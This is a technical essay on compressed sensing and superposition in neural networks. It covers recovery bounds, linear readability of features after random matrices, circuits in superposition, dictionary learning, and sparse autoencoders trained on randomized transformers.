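*Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) showed that a linear program recovers sparse vectors to very high accuracy from a small number of random measurements. Candes, Romberg and Tao and, independently, Donoho gave general conditions under which the linear program succeeds. Garg and colleagues restate the classical result for superposition, which is that there are matrices A with d of order k log(m/k) such that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse z exactly from Az. *Restricted isometric compression of sparse datasets into low-dimensional varieties* (2024) gives a simple sufficient condition, that the restricted isometry constant δ_2k is less than 1/3.

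The recovery also tolerates errors in the activations. In the version that Rauhut and colleagues quote from Candes, Romberg and Tao, if the activations contain an error of length at most η, then basis pursuit that allows for an error of up to η recovers z to within Cη, where C is at most 15.41 if δ_4k ≤ 1/3.

The width needs a logarithmic factor to provide this tolerance. In exact arithmetic, 100 numbers would be enough to identify any 50 active features, since any 100 columns of a Gaussian matrix with 100 rows are linearly independent. But some sets of columns would be so close to dependent that a tiny error would ruin the answer. Baraniuk and colleagues show that no matrix can keep δ_k at a fixed value with a width of lower order than k log(m/k), so random matrices are optimal up to a constant.

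### What the bound gives at width 4,096

In the reference example, k ln(m/k) = 50 × ln 20,000 ≈ 495, about an eighth of the available width. Whether the width is more than enough for recovery depends on the constant that multiplies k ln(m/k).

The constants in the proof are very large. The condition δ_2k < 1/3 limits the distortion of squared lengths for sets of 100 columns, which corresponds to a distortion of about 0.155 in the lengths themselves. With these numbers, the failure bound of Baraniuk and colleagues requires a width of just over one million, enough to give every feature its own dimension. For Gaussian matrices, a sharper standard bound on singular values lowers the required width to about 127,000, which is still 31 times too large.

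The condition is false at width 4,096, so better proofs won't close this gap. Among a million random feature directions, the 99 that overlap most with a given one have an average inner product with it of about 0.062. If z has half of its squared length on that one feature and the other half split equally among the 99, the overlaps all add up, and ‖Az‖² is about 1.8 times ‖z‖², when the condition allows at most 1.33.

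However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary for recovery. For Gaussian matrices, basis pursuit abruptly goes from almost always succeeding to almost always failing as k grows, and Rauhut and colleagues cite Donoho and Tanner for the exact location of this phase transition. When m is much larger than d, basis pursuit recovers a typical k-sparse vector if d is above about 2k ln(m/d), which is about 720 in the reference example. It recovers all k-sparse vectors with the same matrix if d is above about 2ek ln(m/(d√π)), or about 1,600.

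| Criterion, for k = 50 and m = 1,000,000 | Width |
|---|---|
| k ln(m/k) without a constant | 495 |
| Basis pursuit recovers almost every input (asymptotic formula) | about 720 |
| Basis pursuit recovers every input (asymptotic formula) | about 1,600 |
| δ_2k < 1/3, sharper Gaussian bound | about 127,000 |
| δ_2k < 1/3, bound of Baraniuk and colleagues | about 1,030,000 |

4,096 random dimensions are enough for the reference example, with a good margin. By the first asymptotic formula, they would hold about 370 active features out of a million. These figures assume noiseless activations and exact knowledge of A.

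### A random matrix applied to a superposition

A weight matrix W inside a network acts on x = Az, not on the sparse vector z itself. Because x combines fifty overlapping directions, nearly all of its 4,096 entries are nonzero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to W acting on x, but it can apply to the product WA acting on z.

Suppose that A has the restricted isometry property with constant δ₁, and that W preserves the squared length of every vector that A produces from a k-sparse z, to within a factor of 1 ± δ₂. Then

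‖WAz‖² ≤ (1 + δ₂) ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₁) ‖z‖²

and in the same way ‖WAz‖² ≥ (1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₁) ‖z‖². The lower factor falls short of 1 by δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₁δ₂, which is less than the excess of the upper one, δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₁δ₂. The product therefore has the property with a constant of at most

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) − 1

Rauhut and colleagues prove that a random W meets the second requirement. They reuse the net argument, with the nets placed in activation space. Any k columns of A span a subspace of at most k dimensions, and there are as many such subspaces as before, so a width of order k log(m/k) is again enough, regardless of the original width d. The proof requires W to be independent of A, and training can make W depend on A.

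The explicit constants given by Rauhut and colleagues are too optimistic, though. For a Gaussian W and a final constant of 1/3, they state a factor of at most 356, which would mean about 330,000 dimensions for sets of 100 columns. In the last step of their proof, they count the size of the net once instead of once per active feature, and in an earlier step they drop a factor of 2. With both errors corrected, the requirement is again about a million dimensions.

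The bound also gets worse with each matrix. If A and every random matrix after it have constant 0.1, the bound is 0.21 after one matrix, 0.33 after two and 0.46 after three, so it guarantees the sufficient condition for basis pursuit after two random linear layers but not after three. Typical errors grow much more slowly, because independent errors partly cancel. At width 4,096, one Gaussian layer typically changes a vector's squared length by 2.2%, and ten layers change it by about 7%.

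Narrow matrices limit recovery more severely. An attention head's projection to 128 numbers can pass on far fewer features than the layer holds. If WA behaves like a single Gaussian matrix with 128 rows, the formula for typical inputs gives a limit of about seven active features out of a million. When more are active, they all still affect the 128 numbers, but basis pursuit can no longer separate them without extra information about which ones to expect.

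The part of the argument that concerns W needs no assumption about A. *Reconstruction from anisotropic random measurements* (2011) states separately that, with high probability, a wide enough random matrix W keeps ‖WAu‖ within a small factor of ‖Au‖ for all sparse u at once. A random W therefore probably keeps two inputs apart if A does, but nothing applied after A can separate inputs that A has merged. Whether a trained network's features can be recovered after a random matrix thus depends mostly on how well the network stored them before the matrix was applied.

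### Many small values

In a real network, the features outside the fifty active ones are unlikely to all be exactly zero. For this case, Baraniuk and colleagues quote a guarantee that the error in z is at most a constant times σ/√k, where σ is the sum of the absolute values of all but the k largest entries. If the other 999,950 features each have the value 0.0001, then σ ≈ 100 and σ/√50 ≈ 14. This is twice the length of the vector of fifty active values (√50 ≈ 7.1), so the guarantee is useless here.

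Treating the small values as noise gives a better estimate. They form a vector of length 0.1, which a random A maps to activations of about the same length. If the conditions of the noise theorem held, the error would be at most 15.41 × 0.1 ≈ 1.5, a fifth of the length of the vector of active values.

With small values of 0.01, the background has length 10, longer than the signal, but it is spread over 4,096 dimensions, so any one reader direction picks up only about 10/64 ≈ 0.16 of it. A probe for one named feature could still tell 1 from 0 most of the time. A search through all the features would do worse, since the background alone would push about 700 of the million over a threshold of 0.5. At 0.05, the background in each reading is about 0.8, and even the single probe fails. How much a random channel can carry thus depends on the size of the background as well as on k, the number of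 strong features.

### Correlated features and overlapping directions

The theorem covers every combination of k features, so correlations between features do no harm if A is random. They can help, because the union bound only has to cover combinations that occur. If only a billion different sets of fifty features ever appeared, the term k ln(em/k), about 545, would drop to ln(10⁹), about 21. Basis pursuit can't use this reduction, because its objective doesn't depend on which features tend to appear together.

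Unlike a random A, a trained A is influenced by correlations between features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct records of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. With a narrow middle layer, or with weight decay, the networks placed related words close together instead of spreading them apart. The twelve months formed a circle when projected onto two dimensions. The overlap helps reconstruction here because "December" in a passage is evidence for "Christmas".

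Prieto and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by the size of the weights. To keep each feature separate and let a ReLU filter the interference, every direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared weights sum to about the number of features. Storing only the main patterns of co-occurrence takes a sum equal to the layer's width. With the reference example's sizes, the first sum is about 1,000,000 and the second is 4,096.

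If the feature directions for the twelve months lay exactly in a plane, any three of them would be linearly dependent, so δ₃ would be at least 1 and the restricted isometry property would fail. Real directions probably have smaller components outside the plane, which make different mixtures of months distinguishable in principle, but with little tolerance for noise. A decoder that used information about which months tend to occur together could still do well on ordinary text, because it would not have to consider every mixture.

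A single pair of very similar feature directions can remove the theorem's guarantee for every input. Two unit directions with inner product 0.9 give δ₂ ≥ 0.9, and δ_2k is at least as large, so the theorem doesn't apply even to inputs in which neither feature is active. In practice, the errors are mostly limited to that pair. The two directions are still 0.45 apart, and a random W preserves that distance to within a few percent, so moderate noise may make basis pursuit confuse the two features but leave the others unaffected.

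The usual way to check a given A is through its *coherence* μ, the largest overlap between any two feature directions. Rauhut and colleagues use the bound δ_S ≤ (S − 1)μ and require S − 1 ≤ 1/(16μ). For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, μ can't be smaller than 0.0156, however well they are spread, so this test covers at most five columns at a time. Recovering k active features requires covering sets of 2k columns, so the test can guarantee recovery of at most two. Shi and colleagues stress that this is a limit of the test and that recovery can work with many more active features.

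The simulations of Rauhut and colleagues illustrate the difference. They used 512 directions in 256 dimensions with a coherence of 0.088, at which the test covers only a single column, and projected them with random Gaussian matrices of 64 to 224 rows. For each matrix and sparsity level, they generated 100 signals, with 4 to 64 active directions for basis pursuit, and counted how often it found the right ones. Recovery took more rows than with orthogonal directions. Thresholding, which keeps the directions with the largest inner products in a single pass, was clearly the weakest method. Basis pursuit was only slightly better than orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one direction at a time.

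### Basis pursuit is not something a layer does

These results describe what someone with the activations, the matrix and a computer could recover. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) uses compressed sensing this way, as the step in which a researcher extracts sparse features from a network's activations. The network's next layer, by contrast, can apply only one matrix multiplication and one nonlinear function.

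A common algorithm for basis pursuit starts with all feature estimates at zero. In each round, it computes the activations that the current estimates would produce, subtracts them from the real activations and multiplies the remainder by the transpose of A. It then adds a fraction of the result to the estimates and shrinks each one towards zero by a fixed amount, setting any that would change sign to zero. It repeats this until the estimates settle, which often takes hundreds of rounds. The greedy method finds one feature per round, so it needs at least fifty rounds to find fifty features.

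One round resembles a layer, with a matrix multiplication followed by a function that sets small values to zero. But it needs a separate number for every candidate feature, a million in the reference example, where the layer has 4,096 activations. In principle, a deep network could spread a few rounds over several layers for a small group of features it needs. Thresholding fits into a single layer, but Rauhut and colleagues note that its guarantee is weaker. The width it needs grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest active values, and the guarantee holds for one given input rather than for all inputs at once. For a fixed Gaussian matrix, thresholding will fail on some sparse input unless the width grows with the square of k.

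## What the next layer can read with a linear map

A single unit in the next layer is much less able to recover features than basis pursuit. For the unit to work on every sparse input, the width has to grow with roughly the square of the number of active features. A much narrower layer is enough if the unit only has to work on nearly every input, and putting a random matrix in between then makes little difference.

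### Representation and access

Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. *Linear representation* is the formula x = Az. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature has a fixed reader direction b_i for which

|⟨b_i, x⟩ − z_i| < τ

on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. The number τ is the tolerance. Elhage and colleagues had treated the second claim as a consequence of the first, and for a handful of features it usually is. For many features, Garg and colleagues prove that the two claims need different widths. Recovery by search needs a width of order k log(m/k), while linear access needs at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k), and order k² log m is enough.

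The proof that k² log m is enough uses random feature directions. Let each entry of A be +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by a fair coin, so that every feature direction has length exactly 1. The inner product of two directions is then an average of d random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, limits the chance that it exceeds μ in size to 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than μ is at most m² exp(−dμ²/2). This equals δ if

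d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

The next layer can read each feature with that feature's own direction. At most k other features are active, and each contributes an error smaller than μ, so the interference is below kμ. Setting μ = τ/k keeps the interference below τ and gives a width of order k² ln m / τ².

In the reference example, 0.5 is the largest tolerance that lets a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 separate present from absent features. With this tolerance, μ is 0.01, and the formula gives a width of about 645,000 for a 1% chance of failure, which is 157 times the 4,096 available.

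Part of that excess arises because the proof allows for all fifty overlaps reaching their limit at once. Their sum is a sum of 50d random signs divided by d, and it exceeds 0.5 with probability at most exp(−d/400). There are about e^556 ways to choose a feature and fifty others, so a width of about 225,000 is enough. The required width is now about 2k² ln(em/k)/τ², which still includes a factor of k².

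At width 4,096, random directions clearly fail the test. Among a million directions, the fifty that overlap most with a typical feature's direction have an average inner product of about 0.065 with it. If an input activates exactly those fifty features, the reading for the original feature is about 3.2, even though that feature is absent.

### Why no arrangement avoids the square

Garg and colleagues largely rule out the possibility that a better arrangement of directions needs far less width than a random one. Their argument uses the m × m matrix C of all inner products ⟨b_i, a_j⟩, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1 and whose rank is at most d. By a lemma that Alon proved in 2003, such a matrix with n rows and off-diagonal entries below μ must have rank at least of order ln n / (μ² ln(1/μ)).

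Applied to the whole matrix, the lemma yields only one reader and one feature that overlap too much. This isn't a contradiction, because a single overlap slightly above τ/k is harmless. Garg and colleagues therefore apply the lemma to every group of about m/4k features (about 5,000 in the reference example). If the layer is too narrow, every such group contains two features where the reader of one overlaps the direction of the other by more than τ/k.

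If overlaps occur in every group, there must be many of them overall. Turán's theorem limits how many edges a graph can have without containing a large cluster of mutually connected points. Here it implies that some reader overlaps by more than τ/k with at least 2k feature directions. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates exactly k of the features with those same-sign overlaps causes an error of more than τ in the reading.

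### Thresholds and biases

A real unit has a bias and an activation function, and it may only have to detect whether a feature is present. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for this easier task. Features are now 0 or 1, and each reading has to lie above a threshold exactly when its feature is present. If each reader is scaled so that its own feature contributes 1, the threshold must lie between 0, the reading when nothing is active, and 1. If a reader has k overlaps above about 1/k with other features, activating those features pushes the reading above the threshold even when the reader's own feature is absent. If the overlaps are negative instead, activating those features pushes the reading below the threshold even when its own feature is present. A ReLU can't fix this, because it never reverses the order of two readings. Garg and colleagues leave open what a reader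 with two layers could do.

Alon's lemma contains an unspecified constant, so the theorem gives no number for the reference example, but a cruder argument does. The squared trace of any matrix is at most its rank times the sum of its squared entries. If thresholds work on every input, only a few entries in each row of C can exceed about 1/k, and the squared entries in a row then sum to at most about 420. The trace is 1,000,000, so the rank must be at least 1,000,000/420 ≈ 2,400, and the width can't be smaller than the rank. The example's width of 4,096 is above this lower bound but below the 225,000 that random directions need. These calculations don't rule out a special arrangement that works on every input at width 4,096, but random directions can't be expected to.

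These results are consistent with the earlier observation that a ReLU removes most interference. Shi and colleagues point out that bounds which seem to conflict often differ in the decoder they allow, the distribution of the feature values or the error they permit. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues minimized average error, while the quadratic bound applies to decoders that must work on every input.

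### Readers that do not resemble their features

The lower bound leaves the overlaps among the feature directions almost free, and Garg and colleagues show how far this freedom goes. Take nearly orthogonal unit vectors c_1, …, c_m and two more, a* and b*, and set

a_i = c_i + λa* and b_i = c_i + λb*

The readers work because the inner product of b_i with a_j is close to that of c_i with c_j. Every other term pairs two nearly orthogonal vectors. With λ = 3, however, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two readers, while a feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own reader. Sparse autoencoders learn one set of directions for reading features and another for writing them, and Garg and colleagues note that researchers have been unsure which set holds the true features. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a feature has both a reading direction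 and a writing direction.

This arrangement can increase the small leftover overlaps by a factor of up to (1 + λ)², which is 16 here. In the proof, this makes the sufficient width 256 times larger. Garg and colleagues also show that this odd result depends on long vectors. If all feature and reader directions have length 1 and the tolerance is near zero, each reader must coincide with its feature direction, and different features must be nearly orthogonal.

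Long vectors cause much larger reading errors after a random matrix. With fifty active features, the shared component along a* gives x a length of about 150. If a random W of width 4,096 follows and the reader changes from b_i to W b_i, the error of their inner product is proportional to the product of the two vectors' original lengths. Its standard deviation is about √10 × 150/64 ≈ 7.4, which is too large for the reading to be useful. A later layer would first have to cancel the component along the single direction W a*. The calculations below assume that this component has been cancelled or was never present, and that feature directions are random unit vectors that serve as their own readers.

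### Typical inputs

When the input is chosen independently of the directions, the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d) ≈ 0.11, so a threshold at 0.5 lies about 4.5 standard deviations from zero. A normal variable exceeds this threshold about three times in a million. A full scan of the reference example would therefore produce about three false positives alongside the fifty real features, and would miss a real feature on about one input in 8,000.

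Because the errors partly cancel, the required width now grows in proportion to k instead of k². About 4,500 dimensions reduce the average number of false positives to one per input, and 6,300 reduce it to one per hundred inputs. Basis pursuit needed about 720 on typical inputs, so a plain linear reader with a threshold needs six to nine times as many dimensions.

No layer performs the full scan, though. Garg and colleagues observe that the next layer has only one linear reader per unit. With 4,096 units each reading one feature, a false positive appears on about one input in eighty. Having so few readers makes an ordinary layer's task easier than the full scan, but it also prevents the layer from passing on a million features by reading them one by one. Most have to pass through in superposition or through connections that skip the layer.

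### After one random matrix

Suppose that the activations now pass through a square Gaussian matrix W with entries of variance 1/d. The error that W adds to the matched reader W a_i is as large as the existing interference and uncorrelated with it, so the standard deviation rises to

√(2k/d) ≈ 0.156

The threshold at 0.5 is now only 3.2 standard deviations away, and the number of false positives among a million features rises from 3 to about 690, so a reported feature is far more likely to be absent than present. With so few features active, a higher threshold is better. A threshold of 0.7 gives about four false positives and misses one or two of the fifty active features.

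A reader that inverts W still produces only three false positives, but it typically magnifies noise added after W by a factor of about 95. The outputs of W have a typical size of 0.11. Adding noise a tenth of that size to each output raises the inverting reader's error to about 1, and it fails completely, while the matched reader hardly changes.

The best linear reader lies between these two. For noise whose variance is a fraction ρ of the variance of the outputs, it is proportional to (WWᵀ + ρI)⁻¹W a_i. It undoes W along the directions that W does not shrink much, but not along the others, where undoing W would mostly amplify noise. Random-matrix theory gives its error exactly in the limit of large width.

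| Reader, with threshold at 0.5 | Error without noise | False positives | Error with 10% noise | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched reader | 0.16 | 690 | 0.16 | 710 |
| Inverting reader | 0.11 | 3 | about 1 | about 300,000 |
| Best linear reader | 0.11 | 3 | 0.12 | 8 |

So a linear reader can recover almost as much after a square random matrix as before it, as long as the reader is fitted to both the matrix and the noise. The matched reader is simpler and can be built without knowing the noise. We would need experiments with networks to find out whether training finds a reader close to the best one.

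### Several random matrices

With matched readers, each further matrix adds the same amount of interference. Random matrices roughly preserve lengths, so the activations still have a length of about √k when they reach the next matrix, which adds another uncorrelated error of variance k/d. After L matrices the standard deviation is

√((L + 1)k/d)

For the reference example, this gives 0.16 after one matrix, 0.22 after three and 0.37 after ten. At a threshold of 0.5, there are 690, about 12,000 and about 86,000 false positives, respectively.

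If the widths differ, the variance is k times the sum of 1/d over all the widths passed, so the narrowest stage contributes the most. With 50 active features, a single projection to 128 numbers inside an attention head adds 50/128 ≈ 0.39 to the variance, as much as 32 matrices at full width. Matched reading of one of those features already fails after this one projection.

ReLUs between the matrices also systematically shrink distances. They can help, though, if they have a negative bias and act on readings of single features, because readings below the threshold become exactly zero. For example, an extra layer with a million units, one per feature, could write a feature back at full strength only if its reading exceeds 0.5. With twenty active features, the error after one random matrix is 0.099, so the layer produces about 0.2 false positives and the next matrix receives an almost clean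 signal. With fifty active features, the layer writes back the fifty real features along with 690 false ones. Interference after the next matrix then rises to about 0.6, above the threshold, and the errors keep growing in later layers. Thresholding therefore cleans the signal only while interference is well below the threshold, and otherwise makes it worse.

### Noise when layers also compute

A layer of realistic width has to do its cleaning with far fewer units than features. This problem first came up for networks that also compute with superposed values. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) describes how to pack T small networks, or circuits, into one large network when only k of them receive nonzero inputs at a time, by giving each circuit a random subspace of the large network's activations.

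This construction has two kinds of noise. *Read-in interference* is the same error as above. The subspaces overlap slightly, with inner products of variance 1/d, so the weights of an idle circuit receive small nonzero inputs from the active ones. *Read-out interference* arises because the large network has fewer neurons than the circuits have in total, so circuits share neurons, and one circuit may activate a neuron that another depends on. To reduce this, Bushnaq and Mendel assigned each circuit neuron to several neurons in the large network, with the number growing as the logarithm of the layer's size, and averaged over them. Read-out interference then vanishes in very wide networks, and read-in interference sets the limit.

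Their estimate was right for one layer, but not for several. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, found that the errors compound with depth. An idle circuit still has its weights, so it responds to noise in its input, and the next layer receives the responses of all T circuits at once. Without suppression, the error grows by a factor of order √(Ts/d) per layer, where s is the number of neurons each circuit uses per layer.

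A random matrix that only carries features avoids this growth, and the reference example shows by how much. Replace W by a matrix that handles the features individually, reading each one with its direction a_i and writing it back along a new random direction a′_i:

W′ = a′_1 a_1ᵀ + a′_2 a_2ᵀ + … + a′_m a_mᵀ

Each of the million readings contains an error of about 0.11, and W′ writes all of these errors into its output. The next reading then has an error of √(km)/d ≈ 1.7, compared with 0.16 after a plain random matrix. Each further layer of this type multiplies the error by √(m/d) ≈ 16. The plain random matrix has a gain of about 1 for the whole vector, so it passes interference on without amplifying it.

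Linsefors and Bushnaq suppress the noise with the flat part of the ReLU. They assign each circuit neuron to S neurons of the large network so that no two circuits share more than one. They also assume that the inputs to an idle circuit's neurons are far enough below zero that small errors can't switch them on. Noise can then pass only through neurons that an active circuit uses, which are a small fraction of the total. The error in idle circuits stays at order √(ks/d) across layers. The error in active circuits at layer l is of order √((l − 1)kTs²/d²), which grows with the square root of depth instead of exponentially.

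Even so, the network can run far fewer circuits than it can store features. If each of the million features had its own one-neuron circuit, the second layer's error would already be about 1.7, ignoring constants. Keeping the error at 0.25 allows about 21,000 circuits. Linsefors and Bushnaq conclude that storage capacity grows exponentially with the width, but computational capacity grows only quadratically. They also expect each circuit to use few of the large network's neurons, because any connection that carries the signal also carries noise.

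This expectation matters for random weights because a Gaussian matrix connects every input to every output. In Linsefors's preliminary experiments, toy models with a single computing layer developed sparse connections only when she added noise to their inputs to imitate an earlier layer. She describes the work as unfinished and suspects that it used the wrong loss function. A follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, uses a hand-coded network that spreads the signal that a circuit is active over six pairs of neurons. With more copies of the signal, circuits in a network of that size would have to share more than one neuron.

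Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved a related result for features that are either 0 or 1. One layer can take superposed features with interference of order 1/√d and return them with the interference reduced by a constant factor, if there are at most on the order of d^1.5 features, up to logarithmic factors. At width 4,096, d^1.5 is about 262,000, a quarter of the features in the reference example. Alternating these error-correcting layers with computing layers lets a network emulate very deep logical circuits, but the required width is of order m^(2/3)k², which is 25 million for the reference example even without the logarithmic factors. These theorems describe how the required resources grow and give little information about networks of present sizes.

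### Random layers that compute

A random matrix followed by a ReLU can compute with features as well as carry them. Hänni and colleagues prove that such a layer, with Gaussian weights and no bias, makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable. The AND of features z_1 and z_2 is 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. A dedicated neuron can compute it as ReLU(z_1 + z_2 − 1), but a million features would need half a trillion such neurons, one for each pair. For a fixed number of active features, the random layer needs a width of order 1/τ², up to logarithmic factors, for every AND to be readable to within τ.

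The reader direction for a pair of features has one entry per neuron. The entry is +1 if the neuron's random weights for the two features have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs, multiplied by a common scale. If only the first feature is active, the neuron's output doesn't depend on its weight for the second, so the entry's sign is random and the contributions average to zero. If both features are active, weights with the same sign add up and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. The ReLU keeps large positive sums and cuts off large negative ones, so neurons with positive entries have a larger average output than those with negative entries, and this difference is the signal.

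In that theorem, each feature has its own input coordinate. A second theorem covers features that are already in superposition and pass through a square Gaussian matrix, where (W a_1) and (W a_2) replace the two columns of weights. This theorem requires the activations to have nearly the same length on every input, because a neuron's average output depends on that length. Two more layers that equalize the lengths can remove the requirement.

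The error grows quickly with k, the number of active features. Inside each neuron, the other active features act as noise that hides the bend in the ReLU the signal depends on. The signal shrinks like 1/√k while the noise grows like √k, so the relative error at width d is about 2.8k/√d. (Hänni and colleagues end their proof with an error of order √(k/d), but they rescale the signal to 1 without rescaling the error by the same factor.) With five active features at width 4,096, the error is about 0.2, and a reader for a particular pair works most of the time. With fifty, the error is about 2.1, twice the size of the value the reader should detect. The random ANDs are present in the limit of large width, but the reference example is far from that limit.

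One random layer can make half a trillion functions readable without violating known limits on computation, because the layer doesn't select which functions get used. Each AND that a later layer uses needs its own reader direction, which takes thousands of numbers to specify. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing m′ features in superposition takes at least order √(m′ log m′) neurons and order m′ log m′ parameters, for a broad class of tasks that includes pairwise logical operations. For a million outputs, ignoring constants, these bounds come to about 3,700 neurons and 14 million parameters, close to the size of one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

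Hänni and colleagues suggest that probes can pick up such unused combinations, which may explain why Marks (2024) could read the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of concepts from language models with linear probes. By the arithmetic above, present-day layers are too narrow for random weights alone to explain this result when tens of features of similar strength are active. Either few such features are active alongside the probed pair, or training has strengthened the combination.

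## Finding features from outside when the projection is unknown

The readers in the last section were built from known feature directions and a known matrix W. In a trained network, a researcher can look up W but doesn't know the feature directions, and the weights don't show which part of W acted as a random projection. The researcher has to work out the features from the activations alone. Neuroscientists studied this problem before interpretability researchers did, because it also arises when one brain area receives signals from another.

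### A code behind a random bottleneck

The nerve fibers between two brain areas are often far fewer than the neurons in either area. Genes guide the fibers only roughly to their targets, so the receiving area has no information about which fiber carries which signal. In *Deciphering subsampled data*, Isely, Hillar and Sommer (2010) modeled such a connection as a random matrix W that maps the signal x to a shorter vector y = Wx. They asked whether the receiving area could learn the sparse code behind x from y alone, without access to x or W.

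Their method is a form of *dictionary learning*, which alternates between two steps. It starts with a matrix Θ of random directions. For each signal y, it finds the code ẑ that minimizes

‖y − Θẑ‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁

The first step is basis pursuit with an allowance for noise, using the current guess Θ in place of the true matrix. The second step keeps the codes fixed, adjusts Θ to reduce the error, and rescales Θ's columns to length 1. The two steps repeat until Θ converges.

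If this succeeds, the columns of Θ are the vectors W a_i, the feature directions after the projection. The original directions a_i cannot be recovered from Θ alone, because a matrix that reduces the width sends many different directions to the same vector. To check the codes, Isely and colleagues took signals x that had not been used in learning and fitted a matrix R to reconstruct x from ẑ as well as possible. If the codes are right, the columns of R should be the original a_i.

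They tested this on synthetic image patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which a Gaussian matrix compressed from 256 numbers to 128. Each patch was a sum of 8 components out of 256, and the components were single pixels, cosine waves or edge-like patterns, depending on the experiment. In all three cases, R closely matched the true components, though in a different order. The reconstruction error was between 1/2,500 and 1/50,000 of the signal's squared length. For cosine waves, 95.4% of the codes had exactly the right eight components active, and all of them did once small values were set to zero. Eight active components is an easy case, since basis pursuit with a known Gaussian matrix could handle about 49. On photographs, which have no exact sparse code, the method did slightly better than compressed sensing with a dictionary learned from the uncompressed images, though Isely and colleagues caution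 that this comparison is sensitive to the choice of λ.

As biological support, they cite an experiment that redirected fibers from the eyes of newborn animals to the auditory thalamus. Cells in the auditory areas then came to respond much like cells in the visual cortex. The experiment is evidence that a receiving area can adapt to unfamiliar input, but it doesn't test whether the wiring is random or the code is sparse.

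### When the code is unique

A learned code could reconstruct the signals well and still be the wrong one. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions that rule this out. It assumes that every signal is Az for some k-sparse z, and that A sends different k-sparse vectors to different outputs. If a second matrix Â, with as many columns as A, reproduces all the signals exactly using k-sparse codes ẑ, and there are enough suitably varied signals, then the columns of Â must be the columns of A in some order, each multiplied by a nonzero number. The entries of each ẑ must be those of the original z, reordered in the same way and rescaled to compensate. When the signals are observed after a projection W, the theorem's conditions and conclusion concern WA instead of A, and W can remain unknown.

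The proof is short when only one feature is active at a time. With one signal per feature, the signals are multiples of the columns of A. The second code also represents each signal with one column of Â, so each a_i is a multiple of one of those columns. Two features can't share a column of Â, because their directions would then be parallel and A would send two different 1-sparse vectors to the same output.

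When two features are active at a time, the signals with features 1 and 2 active fill a plane, and the signals with features 1 and 3 active fill another. The two planes meet in a line along a_1, which identifies that direction. For larger k, the proof repeats this intersection step, going down one dimension at a time.

This argument needs signals from every combination of features. For a given A, k + 1 random signals from each combination are enough, with probability 1. That comes to about 4 × 10¹⁵ signals for the sizes in the synthetic image experiment, and about 10²³⁷ for the reference example. Hillar and Sommer report that dictionary learning works with less data in computer experiments, so these counts are probably much larger than necessary.

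Other conditions matter more in practice. The second code must reproduce the signals exactly and have the right number of columns. If Â had a spare column equal to a_1 + a_2, an input with both features active could use one column instead of two, and the wrong code would be sparser than the true one. Researchers don't know how many features a network has, so they can't exclude such columns. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the unique answer.

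Hillar and Sommer warn that a researcher who inspects only a code's learned directions could discard a good code. Dictionary learning on randomly compressed photographs produced directions that looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original photographs revealed the familiar edge patterns.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Interpretability researchers usually replace the search for each code with a single pass through a small network. A *sparse autoencoder* computes ẑ = f(Ex + e), where the encoder matrix E has one row for each candidate feature, e is a vector of constants and f sets most entries to zero. Each entry of ẑ is called a *latent*. The autoencoder then reconstructs the activations as a sum of the columns of a decoder matrix, weighted by the latents. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, either with an added penalty on ‖ẑ‖₁ or with all but a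 fixed number of the largest latents set to zero. Because the encoder computes each latent with one linear map and a threshold, it is subject to the interference described in the last section.

To judge thousands of latents, researchers commonly ask a language model to describe the text that activates each one, and then test whether the description predicts new activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues examined what such scores mean in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, comparing the trained models with three random versions:

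- the model at initialization, before any training
- a model with all weights replaced by Gaussian noise that matched the mean and variance of each trained matrix
- the same replacement, except that the trained tables converting words to and from vectors were kept

As a control, they also kept the trained weights but replaced the vector for each token (a word or word fragment) with fresh Gaussian noise, so the same token never had the same vector twice.

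For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 latents and then judged whether highlighted tokens fitted the description. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. The overall pattern held with ten times more training data and across a range of autoencoder sizes.

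The kinds of latents did differ between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread grew with depth in the trained models, but in the random models most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. At layer 20 of a fully randomized model, one latent responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its automatic description, about people or entities with authority over something, was wrong.

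### Where the features come from

One of Heap and colleagues' two explanations for readable latents in random networks is that the input is already in superposition and random layers preserve it. Multiplying x = Az by W gives (WA)z, which has the same form with new directions. The product has this form even if W is the zero matrix, so whether the features stay separable depends on the bounds from the earlier sections.

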